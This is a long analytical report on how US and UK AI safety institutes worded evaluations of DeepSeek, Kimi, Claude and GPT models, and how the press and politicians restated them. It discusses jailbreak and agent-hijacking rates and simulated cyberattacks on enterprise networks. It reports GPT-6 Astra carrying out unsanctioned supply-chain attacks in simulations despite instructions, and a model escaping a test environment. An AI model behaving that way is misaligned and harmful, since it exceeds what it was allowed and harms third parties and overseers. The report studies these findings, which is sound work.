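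Claude's 98% and DeepSeek's 94% came from different tests, so they do not show that the two models were equally weak. UK AISI used a jailbreak it had developed for an earlier Claude and allowed five tries, while CAISI used a common technique on DeepSeek. The requests and the scoring also differed. A model that can be jailbroken with a common technique is easier to abuse than one that requires a technique from a specialist government team.

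The 2025 evaluation also had better evidence for a comparison. In 2024 the institutes relied on other people's research to compare Claude's safeguards with those of other companies' models, whereas CAISI ran the American models through its own test. The gap it found, 94% against 8%, was large enough to justify the phrase "far more susceptible".

However, the 8% does not mean that American models are secure against determined attackers. CAISI itself had reported in an earlier post on hijacking that the upgraded Claude resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that success rates rose dramatically once staff developed new attacks for it. The post advises evaluators to adapt their attacks to each model. Developers can train a model to resist a common jailbreak, and American companies may have done so by September 2025. A low rate against such a jailbreak shows that casual misuse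 has become harder, but the press release could have added in one sentence that expert attackers may still succeed.

The post on Claude's weakness to hijacking presents it as an "insight" into how to evaluate models, while the press release puts similar behaviour in DeepSeek under a warning about national security. The difference in scores justifies some difference in tone. CAISI's mandate and the fact that it depended on Anthropic's goodwill but not DeepSeek's probably explain much of the rest.

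### The case for a firm conclusion and the case against

Supporters of the evaluation can argue that officials have to make decisions, and that comparisons help them. An agency choosing a model for its staff needs to know whether one option is much riskier than another that does the same job, not the exact probability of a disaster. CAISI's results provide that comparison for R1-0528 and the frontier American models. The agency doesn't need proof of Chinese intent either, since an accidental weakness can do just as much harm. Representative Darin LaHood says in Axios that he hopes the evaluation will win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. The wording "may pose a risk" could be enough to justify a limited ban like that when substitutes are available.

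In the same article, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies argues that Chinese models are easier to subvert, more likely to spread party narratives and "spreading fast", and compares them to "Huawei on steroids". His argument connects the test results to adoption, without which the models would not pose a national risk. It also generalizes from DeepSeek's results to Chinese models as a whole.

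Hartford's best objection is that the weakness came from low spending on safety training, and that other open models would have shown the same problem. CAISI tested too few open models to check this. TechRepublic mentions a modified version of R1, made by the Chinese company Huawei and Zhejiang University, that fits his explanation. Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats. If that claim is true, the original weakness came from how DeepSeek trained its model and not from anything inherent in Chinese AI.

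Hartford also points out that open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones. That may explain the gap, but the gap matters just as much to a buyer. A company that connects an agent to its e-mail needs the agent to resist planted instructions whether or not the weights are public, and a lower standard for open models would only hide the risk. Hartford wanted a comparison with GPT-3 too, but knowing how badly it performed in 2020 would not help that company. He is right, though, that openness has security benefits the tests did not measure. A hospital can run DeepSeek on its own machines and keep patients' records there, which it can't do with GPT-5.

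Hartford goes too far when he calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and sometimes echo the Chinese government, and the Cisco and CEIAS studies support this. His charge fits Lutnick's statement better than it fits the tests. NIST describes CAISI as a "key element" in its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", so CAISI was comparing American and Chinese models while having a duty to the American side. NIST therefore had a particular reason to keep Lutnick's conclusions separate from CAISI's findings, but it printed his conclusions first.

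## How the same institutes worded later evaluations

NIST announced the DeepSeek results of September 2025 with a verdict in the headline, a quotation from the Commerce Secretary and a warning about national security. Most of these features are absent from CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models, which suggests that its new mandate did not require them all. CAISI continued to rank Chinese models against American ones, and in May 2026 it gave the gap as a single figure, a lag of "about 8 months".

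In December 2025, NIST published CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. In July, CAISI and UK AISI worked together again and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on what was then Moonshot's latest model. UK AISI also continued to test American models by itself, and in April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model from Anthropic.

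| | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | CAISI | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | UK AISI |
| Title | "CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking" | "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro" | "UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities" | "Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities" |
| Main claim | Best Chinese model at its release, but "still lags behind leading U.S. models" | Capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months" | "Significantly below" the latest frontier models in cyber | "A step up over previous frontier models" |
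| Named rivals | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6, GPT-5 | GLM-5.2; the American models have no names | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others |
| Uncertainty | None beside the scores | 95% intervals for overall scores, none for the months | 95% intervals in the charts | Number of runs, and the range between best and worst |
| Political quotation | None | None | None | None |

### Habits that lasted and habits that didn't

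None of the four publications mentions national security or gives a verdict in its title. CAISI had the same instructions as in September 2025, so the Lutnick quotation and the word "Risks" in the headline seem to have been choices for a single release.

The format probably matters too. The DeepSeek text was a press release for a separate, much longer report, while CAISI's later pages are short research summaries that include some of the method. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also used a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, to announce UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also quotes a politician, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, who praises the institute and says that the report puts "evidence, not speculation" first, but gives no verdict on any model or country. The department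 adds that the report "is not intended to make policy recommendations", whereas Lutnick had advised against relying on foreign AI.

CAISI covered different topics in each evaluation. It covered five topics for DeepSeek, all of those except cost and security for Kimi K2, and only performance and cost for V4 Pro. It evidently did not think the words "as appropriate" in the AI Action Plan required a censorship test every time.

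CAISI's wording on censorship improved in its Kimi K2 evaluation, which gives rates, whereas NIST's DeepSeek report gave only a ratio. Kimi K2 agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI also warns that these scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because it expanded the set of questions. It still calls the model "highly censored" in Chinese without giving a threshold for "highly".

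CAISI writes on its Kimi K2 page that "across all domains, in particular cyber and mathematical reasoning", the model was "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. In CAISI's own table, the improvement was largest in those two fields, though most people would take the sentence to mean that it was especially small there. Kimi K2 gained 14 points on one of the two cyber benchmarks and nothing on the other, about 7 points on each mathematics benchmark, and less than 5 points on everything else. It also had the highest score of any model on one mathematics benchmark, 93.1 against 91.8 for GPT-5. That difference may be due to chance, and CAISI gives no intervals that would help readers decide.

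The joint assessment of Kimi K3 returned to some of the caution of 2024. Its title includes the word "preliminary", perhaps because the institutes published it only a week after the model's release. The institutes warn that their overall estimate for Kimi K3 has a wider interval than the others because it rests on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which consists of 41 real weaknesses in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A model gets credit for how far it progresses towards taking control of the target.

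Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes do not name the American models that Kimi K3 fell "significantly below". Readers therefore can't tell which models the American average includes, or how many. In 2024 the institutes did list the reference models, though they did not always say which one was best. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the Kimi K3 test, so the versions available to customers would have refused some of this work.

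The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives ExploitBench scores of 76.2% for the American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. With 41 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is at most about 10 points if the samples are independent. Kimi K3's 44-point deficit is more than four times that, so "significantly" is justified in both the statistical and the everyday sense. The institutes also write that Kimi K3 "outperforms" GLM-5.2, but the 7.8-point gap between those two models is less than one standard error. Better evidence for this claim comes from a simulated attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

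### How CAISI arrived at "about 8 months"

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from the testing of students, called item response theory. Suppose some students answer different selections of exam questions. A statistician can estimate from the pattern of right and wrong answers how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the version it chose, model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

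$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capabilities.

CAISI converts capability into a points scale similar to the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 200 extra points triple the odds. It gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The ratio of their odds is

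$$3^{(1260-800)/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it should solve the task about 93% of the time (12.5/13.5). With the same gap, GPT-5.5 should solve 58% of tasks that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and 99% of those it solves 90% of the time. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes describe the scale slightly differently, saying that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. That would raise 12.5 to about 14 but leave the 93% unchanged.

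CAISI uses release dates to measure the gap in months. It judges that V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier. It also fits trend lines to the best American and Chinese models, and writes that the American line tends to lead by "roughly 8 months".

#### The benchmarks behind the number

The formula gives each model a single capability score across all benchmarks, but V4 Pro's results are very uneven. It tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics benchmark, where a 460-point capability gap would predict a lead for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. It trailed by 33 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and by 34 on PortBench, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language. On the other software benchmark and the two science benchmarks, it trailed by 5 to 7 points.

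The overall result therefore depends on how much each benchmark counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Of the nine benchmarks in its table, the hacking and abstract puzzle benchmarks are each the only one in their domain, so each counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics benchmarks counts for a fifteenth. GPT-5.5's average lead is 20 percentage points with this weighting and would be about 14 if all nine benchmarks counted equally. CAISI used 16 benchmarks for the trend chart, so these averages are only a rough guide to how the weighting affects the fitted scores.

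Weighting the domains equally is reasonable, since having three mathematics tests doesn't make mathematics three times as important. But someone buying a model for science homework should not expect the same lag as someone buying one for security work.

The cyber result is also the least complete. In a footnote to the table, CAISI says it "imputed" V4 Pro's 32% from a subset of the tasks. It ran V4 Pro on some of the 285 challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its performance on the rest. This is a standard use of the method, but CAISI does not say how many challenges V4 Pro attempted.

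Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public. CAISI calls both "uncontaminated", meaning that models could not have learned the answers in training, although it notes that a limited number of outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Private tests are a useful check because a developer can choose which results it reports. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But as with the private benchmarks of 2025, nobody outside CAISI can repeat the PortBench test.

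CAISI states that it "pre-committed" to its suite and did not select benchmarks by their results. If so, it could not have dropped a test because V4 Pro did well on it. The statement would be more convincing with a dated plan that outsiders could check. Even then, knowledge of earlier Chinese models could still have influenced the suite. By then CAISI knew that those models were far behind in hacking but only slightly behind in general knowledge. The V4 Pro table has no general-knowledge benchmark, while the Kimi K2 table had two. The leading models had scored between 82% and 90% on those two, so CAISI may have omitted them because they gave little room to tell the models apart.

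The eight-month figure is based on GPT-5, but the table of scores doesn't include that model. Four of the benchmarks in the table also appear in the Kimi K2 table, where CAISI did list GPT-5.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, in the Kimi K2 table | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA (science) | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |

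V4 Pro did better than GPT-5 on all four. Unless CAISI got higher scores when it tested GPT-5 again, V4 Pro must have done worse on other tests for the two models to match overall, probably hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench. "Performs similarly to GPT-5" is thus an average across fields where V4 Pro is ahead and fields where it is behind.

#### The missing interval

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score as 800 ± 28, a 95% interval, but gives no interval for the lag in months. The score's interval can be roughly converted to months. If GPT-5 is near 800 points, the best American score rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points equals about half a month. GPT-5's score is also uncertain, which might raise the total error to somewhat less than a month.

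A lag of 8 months is hard to attribute to sampling error if the benchmark suite and weights are right. The choice of suite matters more, and this kind of interval doesn't account for it. "About 8 months on our benchmarks" would have been more accurate than "about 8 months".

### Why other estimates are shorter

UK AISI published its own estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 perform like frontier models released "4 to 7 months before them". The institute looked for an earlier closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that did about as well, and counted the months between the releases, instead of fitting a single capability score.

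Most of the published estimates are below CAISI's, but they rarely measure the same thing.

| Source of estimate | Model | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Its own assessment | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | About 5 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Attack on a simulated network | Probably over 7 months |
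| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Open models in general | General capability | About 4 months |

UK AISI's headline range is the range for GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. On the simulated network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. V4 Pro therefore probably lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, which is close to CAISI's figure. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

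The US and UK governments mostly agree about DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the American figure is "about 8 months" and the British range is "4 to 7 months". The British range is lower chiefly because GLM-5.2, which came out later, was better at hacking. The British institute warns that its results don't apply to other capabilities.

CAISI reads DeepSeek's benchmark table as putting V4 Pro level with models two months old. DeepSeek itself estimates a longer lag, but even the upper end of its estimate is shorter than the lag CAISI estimates. The choice of tests could explain the difference, since the benchmarks that lowered V4 Pro's result most in CAISI's evaluation were ones DeepSeek had not reported.

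Epoch AI's figure of 4 months is for open models, while CAISI compares countries. The best open model in 2025 was not always Chinese, since gpt-oss was one of the strongest on some tests. An average over many models can also hide large differences between them. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited estimates of 6 to 7 months from Epoch AI for GLM 5.3 and 3 to 6 months from Mozilla.

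All these figures measure past lags. If V4 Pro matches GPT-5 after eight months, matching GPT-5.5 may still take a different amount of time. UK AISI calls its own estimate "not predictive" of whether open models will copy the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A lag measured in months can shrink while the capability gap grows, if the leaders are speeding up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi puts that model at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six, and says this is fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now". For example, an eight-month lag at 30 points a month is a gap of 240 points, while a six-month lag at 60 points a month is a gap of 360.

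#### Is the gap widening?

The sharpest criticism of CAISI's chart comes from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which reads it as showing a widening gap and objects that the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows a roughly constant one. The article adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

CAISI writes that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which suggests a steady lag, and does not say that the gap is widening. The impression of a widening gap comes from the chart, whose trend lines depend on which models CAISI counts as frontier models and how it weights the domains. A different index can show a different trend without either being wrong. The Decoder is right that CAISI has a stake in the result, since its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. But if CAISI were set on flattering American companies,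 it would be unlikely to have published the finding on cost on the same page.

UK AISI, by contrast, reports that the gap narrowed from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. The two ranges overlap, and the earlier one comes from internal tests. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 is about 4 months behind the frontier, which is clearly below the old range. Its gap on the simulated network is not clearly below that range, and V4 Pro's is probably larger still. The word "narrower" is therefore well supported for short tasks but doubtful for long attacks.

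The two institutes also interpret the lag differently. CAISI sorts the models into American and Chinese and uses the lag to show which country is ahead. UK AISI tested two Chinese models as well but describes them only as "open weight". It treats the lag as "preparation time", the period in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download something as good. A five-month lag is therefore reassuring in CAISI's account but worrying in UK AISI's. This difference seems to come more from the institutes' mandates than from their data.

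### DeepSeek becomes the cheaper model

In 2025, NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. In 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

CAISI now named the American model and explained its choice. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Its overall score of 749 is slightly below V4 Pro's 800. CAISI then compared the cost of tasks both models had solved. Published token prices show why the result varies. V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new text it reads, $1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens, but less for text it writes, $3.48 against $4.50. It is also much cheaper for text it has already read, which agents send back to the model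 at every step.

CAISI's account is clearer than the one from 2025, but CAISI still generalises from a single model. It wrote in a heading that V4 Pro costs less than "other models of similar capability", but based this on only one comparison model. In 2025, NIST also generalised from one American model, to DeepSeek's disadvantage. Since the exaggeration has now both hurt and helped DeepSeek, it looks more like loose headline-writing than bias against Chinese models.

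The size of the saving still depends on which American model is used for comparison. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which matched it on short hacking tasks, and found that V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper, at an average of $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Both institutes can be right, because Opus 4.5 is an expensive model and GPT-5.4 mini is a cheap one. UK AISI notes that it used advertised prices and ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

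### Simulated networks and real ones

UK AISI's main hacking test changed between 2024 and 2026. The capture-the-flag tasks in the joint reports each tested only a skill or two. By 2026 the institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

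Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts. From this, UK AISI concludes that the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. The institute adds that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

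This is more useful than the "apprentice" percentages of 2024, because the institute names which kinds of target the evidence does and doesn't cover. "At least" is also accurate, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its token limit. UK AISI is equally careful about the model's failure to complete a second range, which represents an industrial plant. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the institute declines to conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

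The joint assessment of Kimi K3 repeats the sentence about weakly defended systems almost word for word, but omits "at least". Kimi K3 had finished the range in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier model. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and 7% to 65% for three. Both models are "capable" in that each finished the range at least once, but a company can't judge from that word how often an attack would succeed. The institutes do give the counts, and add that the best models had finished in six and seven of ten attempts.

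UK AISI has had more trouble with predictions. In its December 2025 press release, the British government said the length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete alone was doubling about every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), the institute had cut this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and in May it said two new models had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. It sensibly left open whether this was a new trend or a single jump, given how briefly the first estimate had lasted.

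#### A "hardened" network

In December 2026, UK AISI reported on Zero Energy, a cyber range it had built to be harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the simulated network of a research company, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and protective software on its computers. UK AISI had not planted a route for an attacker. The model started without a login and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research section.

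Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would be unlikely to succeed in 12 out of 12 runs, so chance is a minor concern. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

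Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute's main claim, that the models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". The claim itself includes the caveat "simulated", so anyone who copies the sentence also copies the caveat. The 2024 posts put their caveats in a separate paragraph.

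The word "hardened" needs more qualification, because UK AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the attack. The institute discloses this and describes the starting point as "assumed compromise". The comparison between the models still holds if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, but the claim about breaking into a hardened network is weaker.

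Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute presents its results as the models' minimum capabilities. Better agent software, a larger budget or human help could produce better results. But the faulty router made the test easier than planned, so the scores are not a minimum for the network that UK AISI meant to build. As in 2024, some caveats mean the scores may be too low, and others mean they may be too high.

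The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own interpretation alongside the results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can dependably break into every well-defended organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones and advised organisations to reassess their risks.

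This division of labour suits both bodies, since UK AISI reports what happened in the simulation and the NCSC, which knows how real networks are defended, advises organisations on how to respond. The 2025 press release had no comparable step between CAISI's test results and Lutnick's advice.

#### What a model can do and what it would do

In September 2026, UK AISI had examined a different question, whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The institute titled its post "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", according to its list of posts. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed one in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its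 own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

These percentages measure behaviour in one set of simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so they are not the chance that a customer's agent will attack someone. The main limitation, which UK AISI acknowledges, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could have made it more reckless if it thought nothing was real, or more careful if it suspected a test. The institute writes only that it is "possible" the model could attempt the same thing outside the simulation.

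"Possible" is a weaker word than "capable", and it fits the evidence better. One completed attack proves that a model can carry out that attack under the test conditions. Predicting how often the model would try it unasked in ordinary use takes much more evidence, because the instructions, safeguards and opportunities all differ.

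## How press, advocates and officials used the findings

On 30 September 2025, NIST wrote that weaknesses in DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to American national security. Three days later, Axios reported that the models "pose risks". Others who retold the institutes' findings changed them about as much, usually by making them sound firmer or broader than they were.

The table below shows how other writers used eight phrases from the evaluations. Some were reporters with little space. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) is a product story for people who work in education. Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, published two short items, *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* (2025) and *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). CADE, a civil-society project, published *US evaluation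 finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, and MLex, a regulatory news service, published *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, was campaigning for government oversight of advanced AI, and Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, was pressing Lutnick about CAISI's leadership and publications.

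| Subject | Original wording | Later wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude | Anthropic: "joint pre-deployment testing" by the institutes | Campus Technology: testing "to ensure Claude 3.5 Sonnet adheres to ASL-2 safety standards" | The company's standard became the purpose of the tests |
| Claude's biology scores | US AISI and UK AISI: "at times exceeding measured human expert baselines" | Center for AI Policy: able to "match and at times exceed the performance of human experts" | Test scores became expert performance |
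| CAISI's instructions | AI Action Plan: "as appropriate, publish evaluations", on censorship and party talking points | NIST: "conduct research and publish evaluations"; then CADE: "mandates federal evaluation of foreign AI systems" | An option on one topic became a general duty |
| National security | NIST: "may pose a risk" | Axios: "pose risks"; Digital Watch: "posing risks"; MLex: "bring" risks | A possibility became a fact |
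| DeepSeek's position | Lutnick: "DeepSeek trailing far behind" | Axios: the models "trail far behind American competitors on performance and cost" | The speaker disappeared |
| Advice to users | Lutnick: "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" | TechRepublic: "reliance on those AI models", meaning DeepSeek's | All foreign AI became one company's |
| The lag | CAISI: "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months" | Digital Watch: "trails US frontier by eight months"; The Decoder: "falling behind in the AI race" | "About" went; in one headline a position became a trend |
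| Kimi K3's safeguards | UK AISI and CAISI: "did not prevent it from attempting" cyber-attacks in their tests | Khanna: guardrails do "not prevent it from attempting" them | A test result became a permanent trait |

These are the clearest changes, so they don't show how often writers alter a finding. Some writers reported the findings carefully. Digital Watch restored "about" in the text of its item on V4 Pro, explained that the eight months came from an aggregate measure, and gave the full range of cost differences. In 2024 MLex kept the institutes' phrase "separate but complementary tests" and reported that only the American biology results were public.

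### A company's standard in a government test

Campus Technology published its story on 7 November 2024, twelve days before the institutes released any results. In its model card, Anthropic had mentioned the government testing and, separately, its own conclusion that Claude didn't need the level above ASL-2 on the company's scale of protective measures. Campus Technology appears to have merged the two statements, so its readers could easily conclude that two governments had checked Claude against Anthropic's standard and that it had passed.

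In their post, US AISI and UK AISI do not mention ASL-2, and they warn that their safeguard results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks". But the post appeared after Campus Technology's article. If the institutes had briefly stated on release day that they had not judged Claude against any standard, Campus Technology would probably not have made the mistake.

### An advocacy group's alarm

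Unlike the institutes' post, the Center for AI Policy named DNA and protein sequences as the field in which Claude with tools had rivalled experts. But it left out the finding from the same list that Claude without tools scored "significantly below" experts in most instances. It also described Claude as "interpreting and manipulating" sequences, when the model had answered test questions about them. It added that this ability could help someone engineer a harmful organism, whereas the institutes had written only that biological discoveries in general can have harmful as well as helpful uses.

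The group hardly changed the wording on safeguards. It repeated that Claude gave "answers that should have been prevented", and even that this was consistent with earlier research. Its account sounds alarming because it argues that a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled in any other industry.

The institutes had set no pass mark, so Claude could not fail in that sense. But the group could reply that "should have been prevented" implies a standard. The institutes made this argument possible by using the phrase in the post, despite the disclaimer in their technical report.

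The institutes had described their findings as preliminary because their time and resources were limited. The Center for AI Policy took these limits to mean that users would probably find more ways around the safeguards, which is a fair inference. It also suggested that companies less careful than Anthropic might be creating greater risks. That may be true, but the joint tests covered only Anthropic's safeguards.

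At a minimum, the group demanded that Congress formally authorise US AISI. It could have supported the same demand with a finding that Claude's safeguards were strong, by citing that as proof that the institute could provide useful assurance.

### Whose verdict on DeepSeek?

Reporters who dropped "may" from the DeepSeek finding had some excuse, because NIST itself referred to "these risks" in the next sentence. Axios made a more serious change by opening with "A new government report warns" and then using Lutnick's phrase "far behind" without naming him, so its readers would take a politician's verdict for the evaluators' own. Lutnick had encouraged the confusion by saying that "the report is clear". "Far behind" also exaggerates the cost finding that Axios lists further down, that one American model cost 35% less.

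Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI in general "dangerous and shortsighted." TechRepublic attributed the phrase to him, but its subheading limited the warning to DeepSeek's models. The narrower claim is easier to defend than his, because CAISI had not tested any other foreign developer's models.

The press more accurately reported the claim that DeepSeek agents were "12 times more likely" to obey an attacker. Axios kept three of its qualifications: the figure was an average, it applied to DeepSeek's most secure model, and the comparison was with American frontier models. Axios did not mention alongside the figure that the tests took place in a simulated environment. Digital Watch replaced the number with "far more vulnerable", but its readers lost little information because the press release gave no rates for hijacking.

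Reporters sometimes included details that the press release left out. According to TechRepublic, DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the evaluation, presumably gpt-oss, received in its first month. The figure does not fit well with NIST's opening claim that DeepSeek lags in adoption, which Digital Watch and CADE both repeated.

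The Digital Watch and TechRepublic reports describe DeepSeek as Chinese and don't use Lutnick's phrase "adversary AI". Members of Congress were using the label before the evaluation. In June 2025, as MeriTalk reported, the leaders of the House committee on China introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without approval from Congress and the White House budget office. Baksh and Friedman (2025), in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, describe the bill as the committee's latest effort to promote American companies over those tied to Beijing.

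### One letter, two versions of a finding

Khanna's August 2026 letter to Lutnick quotes the joint assessment of Kimi K3 accurately near the start, including the words that limit the finding to the institutes' own evaluations. In his list of questions, he omits those words and changes "did not" to "do not", which turns the finding into a general claim about Kimi K3. Such a claim needs more evidence than one set of tests. As further evidence, he cites a report that the model had escaped from another organisation's test environment and reached the internet.

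Khanna also describes CAISI's silence on censorship more strongly as his letter goes on. He first cites reports that CAISI "has ceased publishing" on the subject, then complains of its "refusal to publish". CAISI did leave censorship out of its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but "refusal" is the wrong word if someone else blocked publication. In the same letter, Khanna cites reports that CAISI was "blocked from publishing model assessment reports" and asks why.

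Khanna is more careful when he quotes the AI Action Plan's instructions to CAISI. He keeps the words "as appropriate", although they weaken his case by leaving CAISI some discretion over what to publish.

### Bills and letters on Chinese AI

Politicians can cite an evaluation as the reason for a decision, cite it to support a position they already held, or mention it in passing. Dates help separate these uses, because a bill introduced in February 2025 cannot have resulted from an evaluation published that September. But citations cannot prove that particular wording caused a decision. A member of Congress may cite a report that didn't affect their decision, or act on a private briefing they never cite. Even when a finding did lead to a decision, different wording might have led to the same one.

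Several proposals to restrict DeepSeek came before CAISI's evaluation. In early 2025, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the national security adviser to consider banning federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models, with exceptions for intelligence and research. They pointed out that DeepSeek's privacy policy allows it to send data to China. On 7 February, Representatives Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). In *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, Brown (2025) compared the bill to the existing federal policy on TikTok.

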